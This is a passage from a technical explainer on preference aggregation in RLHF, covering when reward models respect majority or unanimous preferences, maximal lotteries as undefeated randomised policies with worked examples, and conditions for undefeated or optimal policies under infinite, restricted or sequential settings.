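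The larger problem is that the "majority" for each pair consists of one person. If the same annotator ranks all the responses to a prompt, the theorem says only that this annotator's favourite gets the highest reward. If an independently chosen random person labels each pair in the five-annotator example, the result can differ from the population's preference. Everyone prefers y₁ to y₂, so only the other two labels can vary. The recorded winner is y₃ with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and y₁ with probability 40%, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24% of cases. The fit is therefore more likely to put y₁ first than y₃, the population's Condorcet winner.

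If a majority vote among three randomly chosen people decides each pair, the probability that y₃ wins both contests rises only to 42%. With separate panels of 101 people, it is about 96%. The theorem therefore applies to the recorded labels, and it extends to the population only if those labels match the population's majorities. Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's consistency with majorities largely incidental and recommend majority-voted labels when several people judge each pair.

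### Rewards that share parameters

So far, the developer could change one response's reward without affecting any other. But a real reward model calculates all its rewards with the same parameters. In the simplest case, the developer describes each response by a fixed list of numbers φ(y), perhaps taken from inside a language model, and fits only the weights θ in the linear reward r(y) = θ · φ(y).

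Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that a linear reward can reverse even a unanimous preference. Their theorem assumes that the developer sees every annotator's choice on every pair. The loss must be able to fall below its value at a reward gap of zero, and must be either strictly convex or both convex and nondecreasing. The Bradley-Terry loss meets these conditions. For any such loss, there are responses, features and annotators for which every annotator prefers one response to another but the fitted reward ranks the second one higher. An unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit can't make this mistake, because a response that everybody prefers to another also has the higher Borda score.

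According to Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, more flexible rewards don't remove the problem. Their first theorem covers rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree. It assumes that the loss is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero. The Bradley-Terry loss again meets these conditions. The fitted reward can then reverse a unanimous preference and contradict a complete majority ranking, even with two features and three voters.

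For linear rewards, Hollender and Kraiczy construct an example with four responses, where c₀ and c₁ have almost identical features. Two thirds of the voters rank the responses c₃, c₂, c₀, c₁, and one third rank them c₀, c₁, c₂, c₃. All voters prefer c₀ to c₁, but they disagree about every other pair. Because c₀ and c₁ are so similar, ranking them wrongly adds very little to the loss, and the other comparisons almost entirely determine the weights. Hollender and Kraiczy choose the features of c₂ and c₃ so that these weights give c₁ a higher reward than c₀.

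The Condorcet winner, c₃, still gets the highest reward in this example, because the error affects only the bottom two responses. But reversing every voter's ranking also reverses the fitted rewards. Two thirds of the voters then rank the responses c₁, c₀, c₂, c₃, which makes c₁ the Condorcet winner. The highest reward goes to c₀, even though every voter prefers c₁ to it.

A second theorem, under the same assumptions about the loss, shows that neural networks with one hidden layer can also reverse a unanimous preference. It holds for any fixed width of at least two, provided that the parameters stay within a suitable finite bound. In the example used in the proof, the fit contradicts the ranking shared by a majority of voters, so majority consistency fails too. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and transformers. In both theorems, they fix the type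 of reward first and then choose responses on which it fails. A reward model flexible enough to score each response on a given list independently would avoid these particular errors, but it would still rank by Borda score.

Better data can restore unanimity for linear rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under certain conditions, the fitted reward agrees with every unanimous preference, including those between responses that nobody has compared. The proof assumes that the feature differences between compared responses cover all directions evenly and have the same length, that at least two voters have different preferred directions, and that the loss is convex, nondecreasing, bounded below and differentiable with a positive slope at zero. If the lengths vary, the Bradley-Terry fit can still violate a unanimous preference, even when the directions are covered evenly.

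Majority consistency still fails under these ideal conditions if the loss is also strictly convex. Suppose some voters want the reward to increase in one direction and the rest in another. Majority rule requires the reward to follow the first direction when 51% of voters favor it and the second when only 49% do. The fitted direction lies between the two and changes gradually as the split changes. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether majority consistency is desirable in this case, since a compromise may be better than a sudden switch.

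Xiao and colleagues report that the linear reward fit studied by Ge and colleagues reproduces the majority ranking, when there is one, if the labels are majority-voted. It can still violate other conditions, such as unanimity. A linear reward must be able to represent the majority ranking. Scaling up that reward's weights then brings the loss as close to zero as one likes, and only a reward that orders every pair correctly can reach a loss that low.

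However, a rule that respects complete majority rankings may still miss a Condorcet winner if there is a cycle among the other responses. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) addresses this with two linear programs, which search for rewards that satisfy a list of constraints. Solutions to the first respect unanimity and complete majority rankings but can fail to put a Condorcet winner first. The second program arranges the responses in an order and drops the majority results that go against it, which removes all cycles. Its solutions meet both requirements and also put any Condorcet winner first. But the developer must know the majority's choice on each pair, which again takes several annotators.

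### Checking the chosen response

A developer can test any trained reward model by collecting new human judgements that compare its highest-reward response with each rival. In the five-annotator example, y₁ would lose to y₃ by 60% to 40%. With 150 independent judgements on that pair, the probability that y₃ fails to win a majority is at most 5%.

The chosen response must be compared with every other response, not only the runners-up, because one with a low reward may beat it, as E does in the example with five responses. The people making the comparisons must also be a fair sample of the population whose majority matters. Using the reward model to judge the comparisons would be useless, because its top response has the highest reward by definition and would always win.

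If the chosen response loses, another response may still be undefeated. The developer can remove every response with a Borda score below one half, since each must lose at least one contest, then refit the rewards to comparisons among the rest and repeat. In the five-annotator example, y₂ is removed because it scores 20% against its rivals. The second fit compares only y₁ and y₃, and gives y₃ the higher reward. This never removes an undefeated response, but it may end with a response that isn't undefeated, so the developer must check the new choice against every rival on the original list.

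## Randomised policies: why one is always undefeated in win rate

If every response to a prompt loses to some rival, no reward model can pick an undefeated one. But if there are finitely many possible responses, some randomised policy is undefeated in win rate. The proof relies on a theorem that John von Neumann published in 1928.

### The proof

Take one prompt with a finite list of responses and write their majority margins in a square table M. Each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal, because M(z, y) = −M(y, z), and the diagonal is zero. Mathematicians call a table like this skew-symmetric. If one policy draws its response from a lottery p and another from a lottery q, the expected margin of the first over the second is

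p·M·q = Σ_y Σ_z p(y) q(z) M(y, z).

The win rate of p against q is one half plus half of p's expected margin against q, so p is undefeated if that margin is zero or more for every q.

We can treat the table as a game. Two players each pick a response without seeing the other's choice, and the second player pays the first the margin between them. By choosing a lottery carefully, the first player can guarantee an average payment of at least

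max_p min_q p·M·q,

and the second can keep the average payment down to min_q max_p p·M·q. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that these two numbers are equal when both players have finitely many choices and may randomise. Their common value is the value of the game.

The value of a skew-symmetric game is zero. Brandl (2016) explains in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that either player can average at least zero by using the same lottery as the other. The first player therefore has a lottery p* whose expected margin is zero or more against every q. Game theorists call p* a maximin strategy, and social choice theorists call it a maximal lottery. Its win rate is at least one half against every rival.

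We can also prove this directly, without the minimax theorem. Suppose every lottery loses to some rival. For each lottery p, list its expected margins against all the single responses. Every list contains a negative number, since a lottery that lost to no single response couldn't lose to a mixture of them. As points in space, these lists form a closed, bounded and convex set that never touches the region where all coordinates are zero or more, so a flat boundary can separate the two. The boundary's slope gives each response a non-negative weight, and scaling these weights to add up to one gives a lottery q against which every lottery has a negative expected margin. But q is also a lottery, and its expected margin against itself is zero. This contradiction means some lottery must be undefeated.

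The argument requires randomisation because single responses don't form a convex set. With Condorcet's three groups, each response has a margin of −1/3 against one of the others, so a player who can't randomise can guarantee a margin of only −1/3. The argument also requires the expected margin to be linear, meaning that the margin of a mixture of two lotteries is the weighted average of their margins. A head count isn't linear, because each person's vote depends only on the sign of a utility difference.

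When the list of options is finite, some lottery attains the best guarantee, whereas lotteries over an infinite list might only approach it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues make the list finite for language models by capping the length of a response. If a model builds its text from 50,000 possible word pieces and a response can be up to 1,000 pieces long, the number of possible responses has about 4,700 digits. The theorem still applies, even though the table would be too large to write out.

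The proof assumes nothing about individual preferences. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, maximal lotteries don't even require them to be complete or transitive. An undefeated lottery therefore exists for a single judge with cyclic preferences, just as it does for a population whose majorities form a cycle.

### Solving each prompt separately

A policy for many prompts needs a lottery for each one. If the developer can choose every lottery freely, they only need to find an undefeated lottery for each prompt separately, because a policy whose win rate is at least one half on every prompt also averages at least one half.

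Conversely, an undefeated policy must be undefeated on every prompt that users send with positive probability. Suppose that on some such prompt x, a policy π uses a lottery that loses to another lottery q. Let π′ use q on x and copy π on all other prompts. The two policies tie on all other prompts, because a policy's win rate against itself is one half, and π′ wins on x. So π loses to π′ overall.

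Solving each prompt separately makes the calculation far smaller. With ten prompts and three responses each, a game between whole policies would need a table with 59,049 rows and columns, while solving the prompts separately takes ten three-by-three tables. However, this shortcut depends on the policy being free to answer each prompt independently of the others. In a real language model, changing how it answers one prompt usually affects its answers to others, so there may be no parameter setting that produces all the separate solutions at once.

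### The linear program

For a list of moderate length, a developer can find the lottery with a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. The unknowns are the probabilities p(y) and a number v, the worst expected margin that p has against any single response:

maximise v

subject to Σ_y p(y) M(y, z) ≥ v for every response z,

Σ_y p(y) = 1, and p(y) ≥ 0 for every response y.

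Each rival response adds one constraint. Randomised rivals need no constraints of their own, because the expected margin against a mixture is an average of the margins against its parts. The best v is always zero, so any other answer means that the table contains an error.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that the program gives an exact solution and that its size is polynomial in the size of the table. With a hundred responses, it has 101 unknowns and a hundred constraints for rivals, which is a small problem for standard software. Collecting the judgements takes more effort. When nobody has compared a pair, Khalaf and colleagues enter a margin of zero, treating it as a tie. The solution is then undefeated for the completed table, but it might lose if people compared the missing pairs.

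### A cycle worked by hand

Suppose a beats b by a margin of 0.2 (a 60% majority), b beats c by 0.4 (70%) and c beats a by 0.6 (80%).

An undefeated lottery ties with every response it might choose. Its margin against any response is at least zero, and the average of these margins, weighted by the lottery's own probabilities, is its margin against itself, which is zero. So its margin against every response with positive probability must be zero.

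If the lottery uses all three responses, then:

- Against a, 0.6·p(c) − 0.2·p(b) = 0, so p(b) is three times p(c).
- Against b, 0.2·p(a) − 0.4·p(c) = 0, so p(a) is twice p(c).
- Against c, 0.4·p(b) − 0.6·p(a) = 0, so p(b) is one and a half times p(a).

The probabilities are therefore in the ratio 2 : 3 : 1, which gives 1/3 for a, 1/2 for b and 1/6 for c. Checking each rival confirms the result:

| Rival | Expected margin of the lottery | Total |
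|---|---|---|
| a | (1/2)(−0.2) + (1/6)(0.6) = −0.1 + 0.1 | 0 |
| b | (1/3)(0.2) + (1/6)(−0.4) = 0.067 − 0.067 | 0 |
| c | (1/3)(−0.6) + (1/2)(0.4) = −0.2 + 0.2 | 0 |

Since the lottery ties with all three responses, it also ties with every mixture of them. An even lottery would lose to both b and c, with a win rate of only 46.7% against each.

In any cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the example, response c has the largest victory but the lowest probability, because only a little of it is needed to offset b's loss to a. Since c beats a by 0.6 and b loses to a by only 0.2, one part of c offsets three parts of b. The lottery also differs from the ranking a reward model would produce. If all pairs are equally common in the data, b and c tie for the highest Borda score and a has the lowest, yet the lottery gives a twice the probability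 of c.

People with consistent rankings couldn't produce these majorities, because 60%, 70% and 80% add up to more than 200%. At least a tenth of the population would have to hold cyclic preferences themselves. Halving every margin gives majorities of 55%, 60% and 65%, which people with consistent rankings can produce. The lottery stays the same because it depends only on the ratios between the margins.

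The same rule gives an undefeated lottery for the earlier table of five responses, in which every response lost to another. In the table's top cycle, b beat c with 54%, c beat e with 61% and e beat b with 56%, for margins of 0.08, 0.22 and 0.12. The lottery therefore gives b, c and e probabilities of 11/21, 6/21 and 4/21, or about 52%, 29% and 19%. It ties with each of these three responses and beats a and d with win rates of about 58.6% and 59.3%.

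### Which responses the lottery uses

A policy that always gives the same response is undefeated exactly when that response is. Without ties, an undefeated deterministic policy therefore exists if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues prove this and also show that the Condorcet winner is then the only solution. Any lottery that sometimes gives another response has a negative expected margin against the winner, because it ties when it draws the winner and loses on average when it draws anything else. So the solution is randomised only when there is no Condorcet winner, and a response with a 51% win rate against every rival gets all the probability.

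If there is no Condorcet winner and no two responses tie, the undefeated lottery must use at least three responses. A lottery over two responses would have to tie with both, which is impossible if one beats the other.

Liu and colleagues also prove that, if there are no ties, every response the lottery uses belongs to the top cycle. To see why, suppose a lottery p gives some probability to responses outside the top cycle. If p never draws from the top cycle, it loses to every member of it. Otherwise, let q be the lottery that draws from p repeatedly until the result is in the top cycle. When p draws a member of the top cycle, it ties with q on average, because the two then have the same distribution. When p draws an outsider, it loses, because every member of the top cycle beats every outsider. So p loses to q overall.

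The lottery doesn't have to use the whole top cycle, however. If the top cycle has three members, it uses all of them, but Liu and colleagues give an example with four where it leaves one out. Relettered, their table of shares is:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| b | 1/3 | – | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| c | 2/3 | 1/3 | – | 2/3 |
| d | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | – |

Here a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, so all four belong to the top cycle. The only undefeated lottery picks a, b and c with probability 1/3 each and never picks d. It ties with a, b and c and has a win rate of 5/9 against d, which beats a but loses to b and c. To belong to the top cycle, a response needs only a chain of victories leading to every other response, and d gets one from its single win over a. To appear in the lottery, d would also have to do well enough against the others.

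*Reinforcement learning from comparisons* (2013) cites a result by Fisher and Reeves for random contests in which only the winner counts and either side is equally likely to win. The top cycle then usually contains every response, while the lottery tends to use about half of them. Brandl extends this to a wide range of random margins, including independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. If there are n responses, the lottery uses each set with an odd number of members with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, and never uses an even number of responses.

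With three responses, the lottery can use any single response or all three, and each of these four sets has probability 25%. With ten responses there are 512 possible sets. Ten of them contain a single response, so a Condorcet winner exists about 2% of the time, while 252 contain exactly five. But Brandl's result requires that the probabilities stay the same when all the contests between one group of responses and the rest are reversed. This condition fails when a single panel ranks all the responses, because consistent rankings make cycles less likely. It also fails when some responses are clearly better than others, and the lottery will then often use far fewer responses.

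### When there is only one solution

There can be more than one undefeated lottery, but only if the margins satisfy an exact equality. In the worked example, suppose we lower c's margin over a from 0.6 towards zero and leave the other two margins alone. The probability of b also falls towards zero, and the lottery approaches 2/3 for a and 1/3 for c. If the margin falls below zero, a beats both rivals and gets all the probability. When a and c tie exactly, the 2/3–1/3 lottery and the one that always picks a are both undefeated, and so is every mixture of them.

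More generally, a mixture of undefeated lotteries is undefeated, because its margin against any rival is an average of their margins, which are all zero or more. So there is either one undefeated lottery or infinitely many. The earlier six-voter example also has infinitely many. Option A ties with B1, B2 and B3, which form a cycle, so both A and the even lottery over the three Bs are undefeated.

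Brandl proves that the undefeated lottery is unique with probability one if the margins come from a continuous distribution. If there are several undefeated lotteries, at least one of them ties with a response it doesn't use. Let S be the set of responses this lottery uses. The lottery ties with every response in S and with the extra response, so weighting the margins by its probabilities gives a total of zero for each of them. This is possible only if the table of margins for S has a determinant of zero, both with and without the extra response. One of these two tables has an even number of rows. A skew-symmetric table with an even number of rows has a determinant of zero only if its entries satisfy a particular equation, and random continuous margins almost never do.

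A skew-symmetric table with an odd number of rows always has a determinant of zero. Reversing the sign of every entry in a skew-symmetric table gives its mirror image, which has the same determinant. But when the number of rows is odd, reversing every sign also reverses the sign of the determinant, so the determinant must be zero. This is why the three equations in the worked example were consistent, and why a unique solution always uses an odd number of responses.

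Vote margins on a real panel are whole numbers rather than continuous, but the solution is still unique whenever an odd number of people rank the responses without ties. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) credits this result to Laffond and colleagues (1997) and Le Breton (2005). With 101 people, the number who prefer y to z minus the number who prefer z to y is always odd. A table with an even number of rows, zeros on its diagonal and odd whole numbers everywhere else has an odd determinant, which can't be zero. By Brandl's argument, there can't be a second solution.

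### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the average over draws, and any single draw may lose. In the worked example, the policy gives response a one third of the time, and whenever it does, 80% of people would prefer c. When it gives b, 60% would prefer a, and when it gives c, 70% would prefer b. If no response is undefeated, a majority would prefer another response to whichever one the policy gives.

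The lottery is protected because a rival policy must choose its response without knowing the outcome of the draw. A rival who could see the response first and then answer with whatever beats it would have a win rate of

(1/3)(0.8) + (1/2)(0.6) + (1/6)(0.7) ≈ 68%.

The policy must also stay random when people use it. If the developer set the model to give only its most probable response, it would always give b, which loses to a by 60% to 40%.

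The average matters more when the policy acts often. If many users send the same prompt, about a third of them will see a, half will see b and a sixth will see c, so the win rate describes the results across those users. When a group votes once to choose one option for everybody, the lottery picks an option that a majority would replace with another. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* also mentions a non-random interpretation, in which the probabilities are shares of a divisible resource such as time or a budget.

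The win rate also averages over people, so a lottery can tie with every rival across the whole population and still give one group of users responses they consistently dislike. The lottery is undefeated only against the responses in the table, so adding a new response may require a different lottery.

### A solution found several times

Germain Kreweras first described maximal lotteries at seminars in the early 1960s and published his paper in 1965. Peter Fishburn proposed them independently in 1984 and studied them in more detail. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists then each rediscovered them or a close variant.

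These versions don't all use the same table. Kreweras and several later authors counted only who wins each contest, replacing every positive margin with +1 and every negative one with −1. Fishburn's definition allows both this and the actual margins. For the cycle with majorities of 60%, 70% and 80%, the version that ignores margin sizes gives each response a probability of 1/3. Against any rival, a response drawn from that lottery is as likely to be the majority's choice as the rival is, but the lottery's win rate against b and c is below one half. Only the version with actual margins guarantees a policy that is undefeated in win rate.

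Some researchers have considered using the method in elections. In 1992, the political scientists Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover saw nothing unfair in it but doubted whether society would accept so much reliance on chance. They noted that ancient Athenians chose public officials by lot. In 2010, the computer scientists Ronald Rivest and Emily Shen recommended the method for practical use and thought it was probably easier to implement than instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. In matching problems, where the options are complete assignments of people to jobs or partners, the same solution is called a mixed popular matching.

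In the machine learning paper *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík and colleagues studied a duelling bandit problem in which the learner also receives some information about each situation. They argued that it is often unrealistic to assume that a Condorcet winner exists, so they looked instead for a randomised policy that beats or ties every other policy, which they called a von Neumann winner.

Language model researchers reached the same solution by studying games between policies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with first studying this approach to learning from human preferences, and equates its goal, a Nash equilibrium, with a von Neumann winner. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Munos and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023),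 deriving the equilibrium from von Neumann's theorem. Halpern and colleagues note that when the list of responses is finite and there is no penalty for drifting from the original model, the equilibrium policy on each prompt is exactly the maximal lottery for that prompt's margins.

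## Where the guarantee stops: infinite choices, restricted policies and sequences of actions

The proof that some randomised policy is undefeated in win rate assumes that there are finitely many responses and that the developer can choose any distribution over them. It also treats each response as a single choice, although a conversation or a robot's task involves many choices in a row. Without these assumptions, an undefeated policy may still exist, but only under further conditions.

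### Endless lists of responses

Suppose a prompt has an endless list of responses y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, and everybody prefers each response to all the earlier ones. Any policy's probabilities add up to one, so for some n, the policy gives one of the first n responses at least 99% of the time. Everybody prefers yₙ₊₁ to all of these, so a policy that always gives yₙ₊₁ has a win rate of at least 99% against the original policy. The same argument works for any percentage below 100, so no policy is undefeated or even close to it.

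An infinite list doesn't always cause this problem. If everybody preferred earlier responses, y₁ would be undefeated. The problem arises when the improvements never end and the list contains no response that they lead up to.

Two conditions together rule this out. First, the responses must form a compact set, meaning that every infinite sequence of responses has a subsequence that closes in on some response in the set. A closed and bounded region is compact, such as all the settings of a few sliders that each run from a minimum to a maximum. Second, the majority margin must be continuous, so that a small change to either response changes the margin only slightly.

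We can show that these conditions are enough by covering the set with finer and finer grids, each containing finitely many responses. Each grid has an undefeated lottery, and by compactness some subsequence of these lotteries approaches a limit. If the limit lost to some response z, then by continuity the lotteries in that subsequence would, on sufficiently fine grids, lose to a grid point near z. That is impossible because each lottery is undefeated on its own grid, so the limit is undefeated.

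A compact set of responses doesn't guarantee an undefeated policy if the margin is discontinuous. Suppose people prefer longer responses, but the system cuts off any response that reaches the maximum length, and everybody ranks a cut-off response last. If length can take any value up to and including the maximum, the set is compact, but the margin jumps at the maximum. Every policy then loses to any response close enough to the maximum length without reaching it.

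An undefeated policy can still exist when the margin is discontinuous. This happens when each person has a favourite length and prefers whichever summary is closer to it. If two summaries fall on either side of 100 words, one can beat the other by a large margin however close their lengths are, but two identical summaries tie. The margin is therefore discontinuous, but the median favourite length is still undefeated.

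A length limit keeps a language model's set of possible responses finite, so the guarantee holds, but the limit may also determine which policy is undefeated. If everyone prefers longer responses, the undefeated policy always gives a response of the maximum length, and doubling the limit allows a new policy that everyone prefers to the old one.

The length limit is harmless if every text over the limit has a substitute within it that does at least as well against every rival. A policy that is undefeated among the shorter texts doesn't lose to the substitute, and it does at least as well against the long text, so it doesn't lose to the long text either.

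### When only some policies are available

A developer may also have to choose from a restricted set of policies. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) shows that some policy in the set loses to no other policy in the set, assuming that the set is compact and convex. The proof uses a 1958 theorem by Maurice Sion, which extends von Neumann's. A convex set contains every mixture of its members. Following a mixture means drawing one policy at random and using it for the whole response.

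One such set contains all policies within a fixed divergence of a reference policy. The usual measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is

KL(p, ref) = Σ_y p(y) ln(p(y) / ref(y)).

The divergence of a mixture is never more than the average divergence of its parts, so mixing two policies within the limit gives another policy within it. When the list of responses is finite, the set of policies within the limit is also closed and bounded, so it contains an undefeated policy.

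That policy may still lose to one outside the set. Suppose 70% of people prefer y to z, the reference policy gives each with probability 50%, and the limit on divergence is about 0.193. The developer can then give y any probability from 20% to 80%. The policy that gives y with probability 80% is undefeated in this set, but always giving y would beat it 54% of the time. A fixed limit restricts which policies are available, while a penalty on divergence changes what the training maximises.

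A neural network with a fixed design can represent a set of policies that isn't convex, because the same parameters affect many choices. Suppose a small model plans a weekend by choosing an outdoor or indoor activity for each day. It has one parameter, s, and chooses outdoors with probability s on each day independently. People care only about the number of outdoor days:

- Plan a has two outdoor days and comes up with probability s².
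- Plan b has one day of each kind and comes up with probability 2s(1 − s).
- Plan c has two indoor days and comes up with probability (1 − s)².

Suppose Condorcet's three groups judge these plans, so that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two thirds to one third. The expected margin of a model with parameter t over a model with parameter s is

(t − s)(6st − 3s − 3t + 2) / 3.

When t is close to s, the second factor is close to 6(s − ½)² + ½, which is positive. So every model with s < 1 loses to a model with a slightly higher chance of outdoor activities. The model with s = 1, which always plans two outdoor days, loses to the model with s = 0, which always plans two indoor days. No setting of the parameter is undefeated, even though the settings form a compact set and the margin is continuous.

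Mixing whole policies solves the problem. Before each weekend, the developer can choose s = ½ with probability 2/3, s = 1 with probability 1/6 and s = 0 with probability 1/6. Each plan then has probability 1/3, and this even lottery is undefeated. The same setting must apply to both days. If the developer drew a new setting each day, each day would independently be outdoors with probability ½, which is the same as using s = ½ throughout.

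The finite theorem also applies with trained models in place of responses, so any finite collection of models has an undefeated mixture, even if the models beat one another in a cycle. However, the developer may have to keep several models. Swamy and colleagues point out that if the set of allowed policies is convex, a single policy can replace the mixture by giving each outcome the weighted average of its probabilities under the separate policies. In the weekend example, no single setting of s can do this.

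The failure also depends on cyclic preferences. If the margin between two responses were always the difference between their rewards, the policy with the highest average reward would be undefeated in any compact set, convex or not.

### Why a policy may need memory

Researchers in reinforcement learning describe a longer task as a series of steps. At each step, the system observes the current state and chooses an action, which affects the next state. The sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory. A Markov policy chooses each action using only the current state and the step number, while a history-dependent policy can also use earlier states and actions.

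In the weekend example, suppose the state records only which day it is. A Markov policy then chooses outdoors with probability u on Saturday and v on Sunday. Raising Sunday's probability from v to v′ produces a policy that beats the old one by an expected margin of

(v′ − v)(1 − 3u(1 − u)) / 3.

This is always positive, because u(1 − u) is at most one quarter. The same is true of raising Saturday's probability. So the only policy that could be undefeated is always choosing outdoors, but that loses to always choosing indoors.

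A policy with memory, however, can choose by a fair coin toss on Saturday and repeat that choice on Sunday with probability 2/3. Each of the three plans then has probability 1/3, so the policy is undefeated.

The Markov policies in this example form a convex set, a square, since u and v can each take any value from 0 to 1. But the existence proof requires that for any two policies, the set also contains one whose distribution over trajectories is the average of theirs. Choosing one of the two policies at random for the whole weekend produces that average, whereas averaging their probabilities for each day can produce a different distribution.

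History-dependent policies meet this requirement. Any mixture of them is equivalent to a single policy that, after each history, takes each action with the same probability as the mixture. So with finitely many states, actions and steps, some history-dependent policy is undefeated, whatever people's preferences over trajectories.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) turns the search for an undefeated policy into a game between two players who act in separate copies of the same environment. Each player sees only their own history, and people then compare the two finished trajectories. An equilibrium policy in this game is undefeated, but in general it may depend on the whole history.

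Policies don't need memory if people compare only the final states. For any history-dependent policy, there is a Markov policy that takes each action in each state at each step with the same frequency. The two policies reach every final state with the same probability, so they have the same win rate against every rival.

Wang and colleagues use this idea to remove the memory from a policy they have already found. They run the policy many times, count its actions in each state at each step, and build a Markov policy from the counts. If no rival had a win rate above 51% against the original policy, none is likely to have one above 52% against the new policy, given enough runs. The number of runs needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions.

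Whether a policy needs memory therefore depends on what the state includes. If Sunday's state included Saturday's activity, a Markov policy could repeat Saturday's choice with probability 2/3. A language model already has this kind of information because it reads the preceding text, unless the conversation is too long for it to read in full.

The best policy may depend on history even when a score represents people's preferences. *Dueling RL* (2021) notes that this can happen when the score for a whole trajectory is not the sum of scores for individual steps. Allowing policies to depend on history makes the search much larger. With two states, two actions and ten steps, a deterministic Markov policy specifies 20 actions, one for each state at each step, while a deterministic history-dependent policy specifies an action for each of 699,050 possible histories.

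Swamy and colleagues allow preferences over whole trajectories, so the theoretical version of their algorithm updates the policy separately for each history, but their experiments use Markov policies. In one task, a simulated robot had to maximise its total reward while keeping the amount earned in the last quarter of the trajectory below a limit. A robot that earned reward at a steady rate could collect at most four times that limit. The self-play algorithm consistently exceeded this total, while a method with a trained reward model often struggled to do so. Markov policies can therefore learn some behaviour that changes during a task, but the experiment didn't compare them with history-dependent policies.

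*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) identifies another case in which memory is unnecessary. The task continues indefinitely, and people compare individual moments, each consisting of a state and an action, instead of whole trajectories. Let x(s, a) be the long-run share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a. The margin between two policies is the average margin between two moments, one drawn from each policy's x.

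The result requires the environment to be unichain, which roughly means that a fixed rule for choosing actions can't leave the system permanently stuck in one of several separate groups of states. The possible long-run shares then form a compact convex set. For any history-dependent policy whose long-run shares exist, a policy that takes action a in state s with probability

x(s, a) / Σ_a′ x(s, a′)

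has the same shares. This policy uses the same rule at every step and doesn't need to remember anything. So some policy of this kind is undefeated, even against rivals with memory.

It is also practical to calculate in small environments. With 20 states and three actions, there are about 3.5 billion deterministic rules, but the linear program in the paper has 81 variables and 141 constraints. But the method can't represent preferences like those about the weekend, because people who judge each day separately can't object to a particular combination of days.

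### When a best policy exists

A developer might want a policy that is not just undefeated but at least as good as every alternative at every point in a task. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2024) studies when such a policy exists, assuming finite sets of observations and actions and a fixed number of steps. In a conversation, the observations are the user's messages and the actions are the model's replies. The next observation may depend on the entire history.

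Each policy produces a probability distribution over trajectories. The paper starts from a preference relation between these distributions, without assuming that it comes from a reward. D^π(h) is the distribution that results from following policy π after history h. A policy π is optimal if D^π(h) is at least as good as D^π′(h) for every history h that can occur and every other policy π′.

It might seem enough for the preferences to be complete and transitive, meaning that they rank all distributions from best to worst, possibly with ties. A counterexample in the paper shows that it isn't. We can describe it as a conversation in which a model replies twice, each time briefly or in detail. After the first reply, the user is equally likely to send a question or a comment. The preferences rank distributions as follows:

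- If every conversation in a distribution begins with a brief reply followed by a question, more detailed replies are better.
- Otherwise, fewer detailed replies are better.

At the start, the user is not certain to ask a question under any policy, so the second rule applies and the best policy always replies briefly. But once the model has replied briefly and the user has asked a question, the first rule applies and a detailed reply is better. An optimal policy would have to reply both briefly and in detail at that point, so none exists.

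The paper rules out such reversals with a condition called consistency. If B is at least as good as A, then for any distribution C and any probability α strictly between 0 and 1,

αB + (1 − α)C must be at least as good as αA + (1 − α)C.

The conversation violates this condition. If the user responds to a brief reply with a question, a detailed reply is better than another brief one, but adding a chance that the user sends a comment instead of a question reverses the preference.

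Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that an optimal policy exists whenever preferences over the distributions that can occur are complete, transitive and consistent. Their proof works backwards from the last step. After each history with one action left, one of the finitely many actions must be at least as good as the rest. One step earlier, each action leads to a mixture of possible next observations, and the best continuation after each is already known. By consistency, using the best continuation after every observation is at least as good as using any other. The policy can therefore choose the best action at this step too, and so on back to the start.

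The optimal policy can be deterministic, because a random choice among actions can't be better than the best of those actions. The theorem also shows that a policy is optimal if, after every possible history, changing one action and then returning to the policy would not be an improvement.

These conditions are weaker than assuming a reward. Suppose people rank policies by expected accuracy and use expected politeness only to break ties. If accuracy and politeness can vary independently, no reward can represent this ranking, because any positive weight on politeness would sometimes outweigh a small difference in accuracy. But the preferences are complete, transitive and consistent, so an optimal policy exists.

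In another of the paper's examples, people treat a particular disaster as an unacceptable risk and rank every policy that might cause it below every policy that can't. They rank the safe policies by expected utility and the others by their probability of disaster. If people prefer one safe outcome to another and we mix each with the same chance of disaster, they become indifferent between the two mixtures. Consistency permits this because it only requires that mixing not reverse a preference, but ranking by expected reward would preserve the original preference.

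An optimal policy with limited memory may not exist, even under these conditions. A policy that can't distinguish between several histories of the same length must choose the same way after all of them. The paper proves that an optimal limited-memory policy exists exactly when, for every such group of possible histories, at least one action is optimal after every history in the group.

### Optimal and undefeated policies

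The theorem about optimal policies doesn't apply to majority preferences that form a cycle, because these aren't transitive. They can also violate consistency. For example, with Condorcet's three groups, a beats b, but an even lottery over a and c has a win rate of only 45.8% against an even lottery over b and c. An undefeated policy still exists here, but it must be randomised, whereas the theorem always provides a deterministic one.

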